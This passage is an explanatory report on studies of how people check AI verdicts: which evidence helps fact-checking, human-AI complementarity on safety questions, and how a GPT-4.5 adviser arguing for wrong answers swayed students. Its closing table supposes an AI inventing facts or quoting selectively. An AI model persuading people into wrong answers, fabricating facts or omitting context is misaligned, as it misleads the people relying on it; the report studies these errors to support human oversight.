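Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's output help people check the accuracy of a sentence. Their AI searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each factual claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers compared versions of this output with different parts hidden, using the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI was least confident. Its verdicts on those sentences were right only 60.5% of the time.

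The most useful version showed the search results and the chosen quotes but hid the reasoning and the verdict. When the AI was right, it raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without help. Discrimination therefore rose from about 33 points to 43. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right but lost accuracy when it was wrong.

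Search results without the AI's chosen quotes made no significant difference. People in every group could search the web themselves, so the AI probably helped mainly by finding the relevant passage. Its quotes may also have been useful when its verdict was wrong, because an AI can find the right evidence and then misread it.

Jain and colleagues then combined people's judgments with the AI's. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people.

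| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on those sentences | 91.3% |

People and the AI together did better than the AI alone, a result few studies have found. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

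The evidence also helped less as people gained practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped people on the uncertain ones. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

### Help without evidence

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 416 people and 3,957 questions on subjects such as factual accuracy, deception by AI models and unsafe actions by AI agents. One assistant listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The other split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers. Neither assistant could search for evidence.

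| | Questions the AI got wrong: without help | With help | All questions: without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Question split into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The figures show how often the most common answer among three people was right. With either kind of help, people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but overall accuracy barely changed. The right answer was sometimes on the list when the AI's first choice was wrong, but people who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

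Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the differences. The questions were also unlike those in the DeepMind study, so a lack of evidence may not explain why the results were worse. Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's by confidence didn't work well here either. It was on average 0.3 points less accurate than relying on whichever of the two was better overall for every question.

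### Learning whether the adviser is usually right

Someone who can't check a verdict might still learn how much to trust the AI from its earlier verdicts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this in November 2026. In its third experiment, psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5.

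In the first four conversations, the adviser argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The fifth conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students adopted that answer.

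| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the correct answers did not follow one adviser significantly more often than the other (38% versus 48%). Those who did followed the reliable adviser far more often. But this adviser was wrong in the last conversation, and two-thirds of the students gave up a correct answer because of it, even though students had averaged about 95% confidence in those answers. Feedback seems to have protected students from the unreliable adviser but made it easier for the reliable one to mislead them.

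A track record shows how often an adviser is right, but not whether it is right this time. Relying on that record can be sensible, but it doesn't verify the verdict. As Fok and Weld point out, someone who defers to an AI purely because of its past accuracy can't do better than the AI.

Other students received only the adviser's answer. In the fifth round, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Arguments were also more persuasive when the adviser was right. In the first four rounds without feedback, when the student and the adviser disagreed, the adviser persuaded the student in 81% of conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Answers alone were no more persuasive when they were right (25%) than when they were wrong (32%).

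Outside a laboratory, this kind of feedback is often missing. People tend to ask AI systems about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other factors, and some historical and political questions never get a clear answer.

### Which errors each check can reveal

These checks reveal different kinds of error. Suppose that something is wrong with the explanation of the oil-spill verdict.

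| Possible problem | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The verdict doesn't follow from the stated facts | The explanation itself |
| The AI invented the two blowouts in 1970 | A genuine quote from a record of oil spills |
| The AI quoted a real sentence but left out one that changes its meaning | The whole document |
| The document is mistaken | A second source that doesn't rely on the first |
| The AI is often wrong about oil spills | The correct answers to earlier questions about them |

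Someone who has only the explanation can see only the first problem. The last check requires no knowledge of oil spills, but it can only show whether the verdict is more or less likely to be wrong, while the other checks can show what the mistake is.
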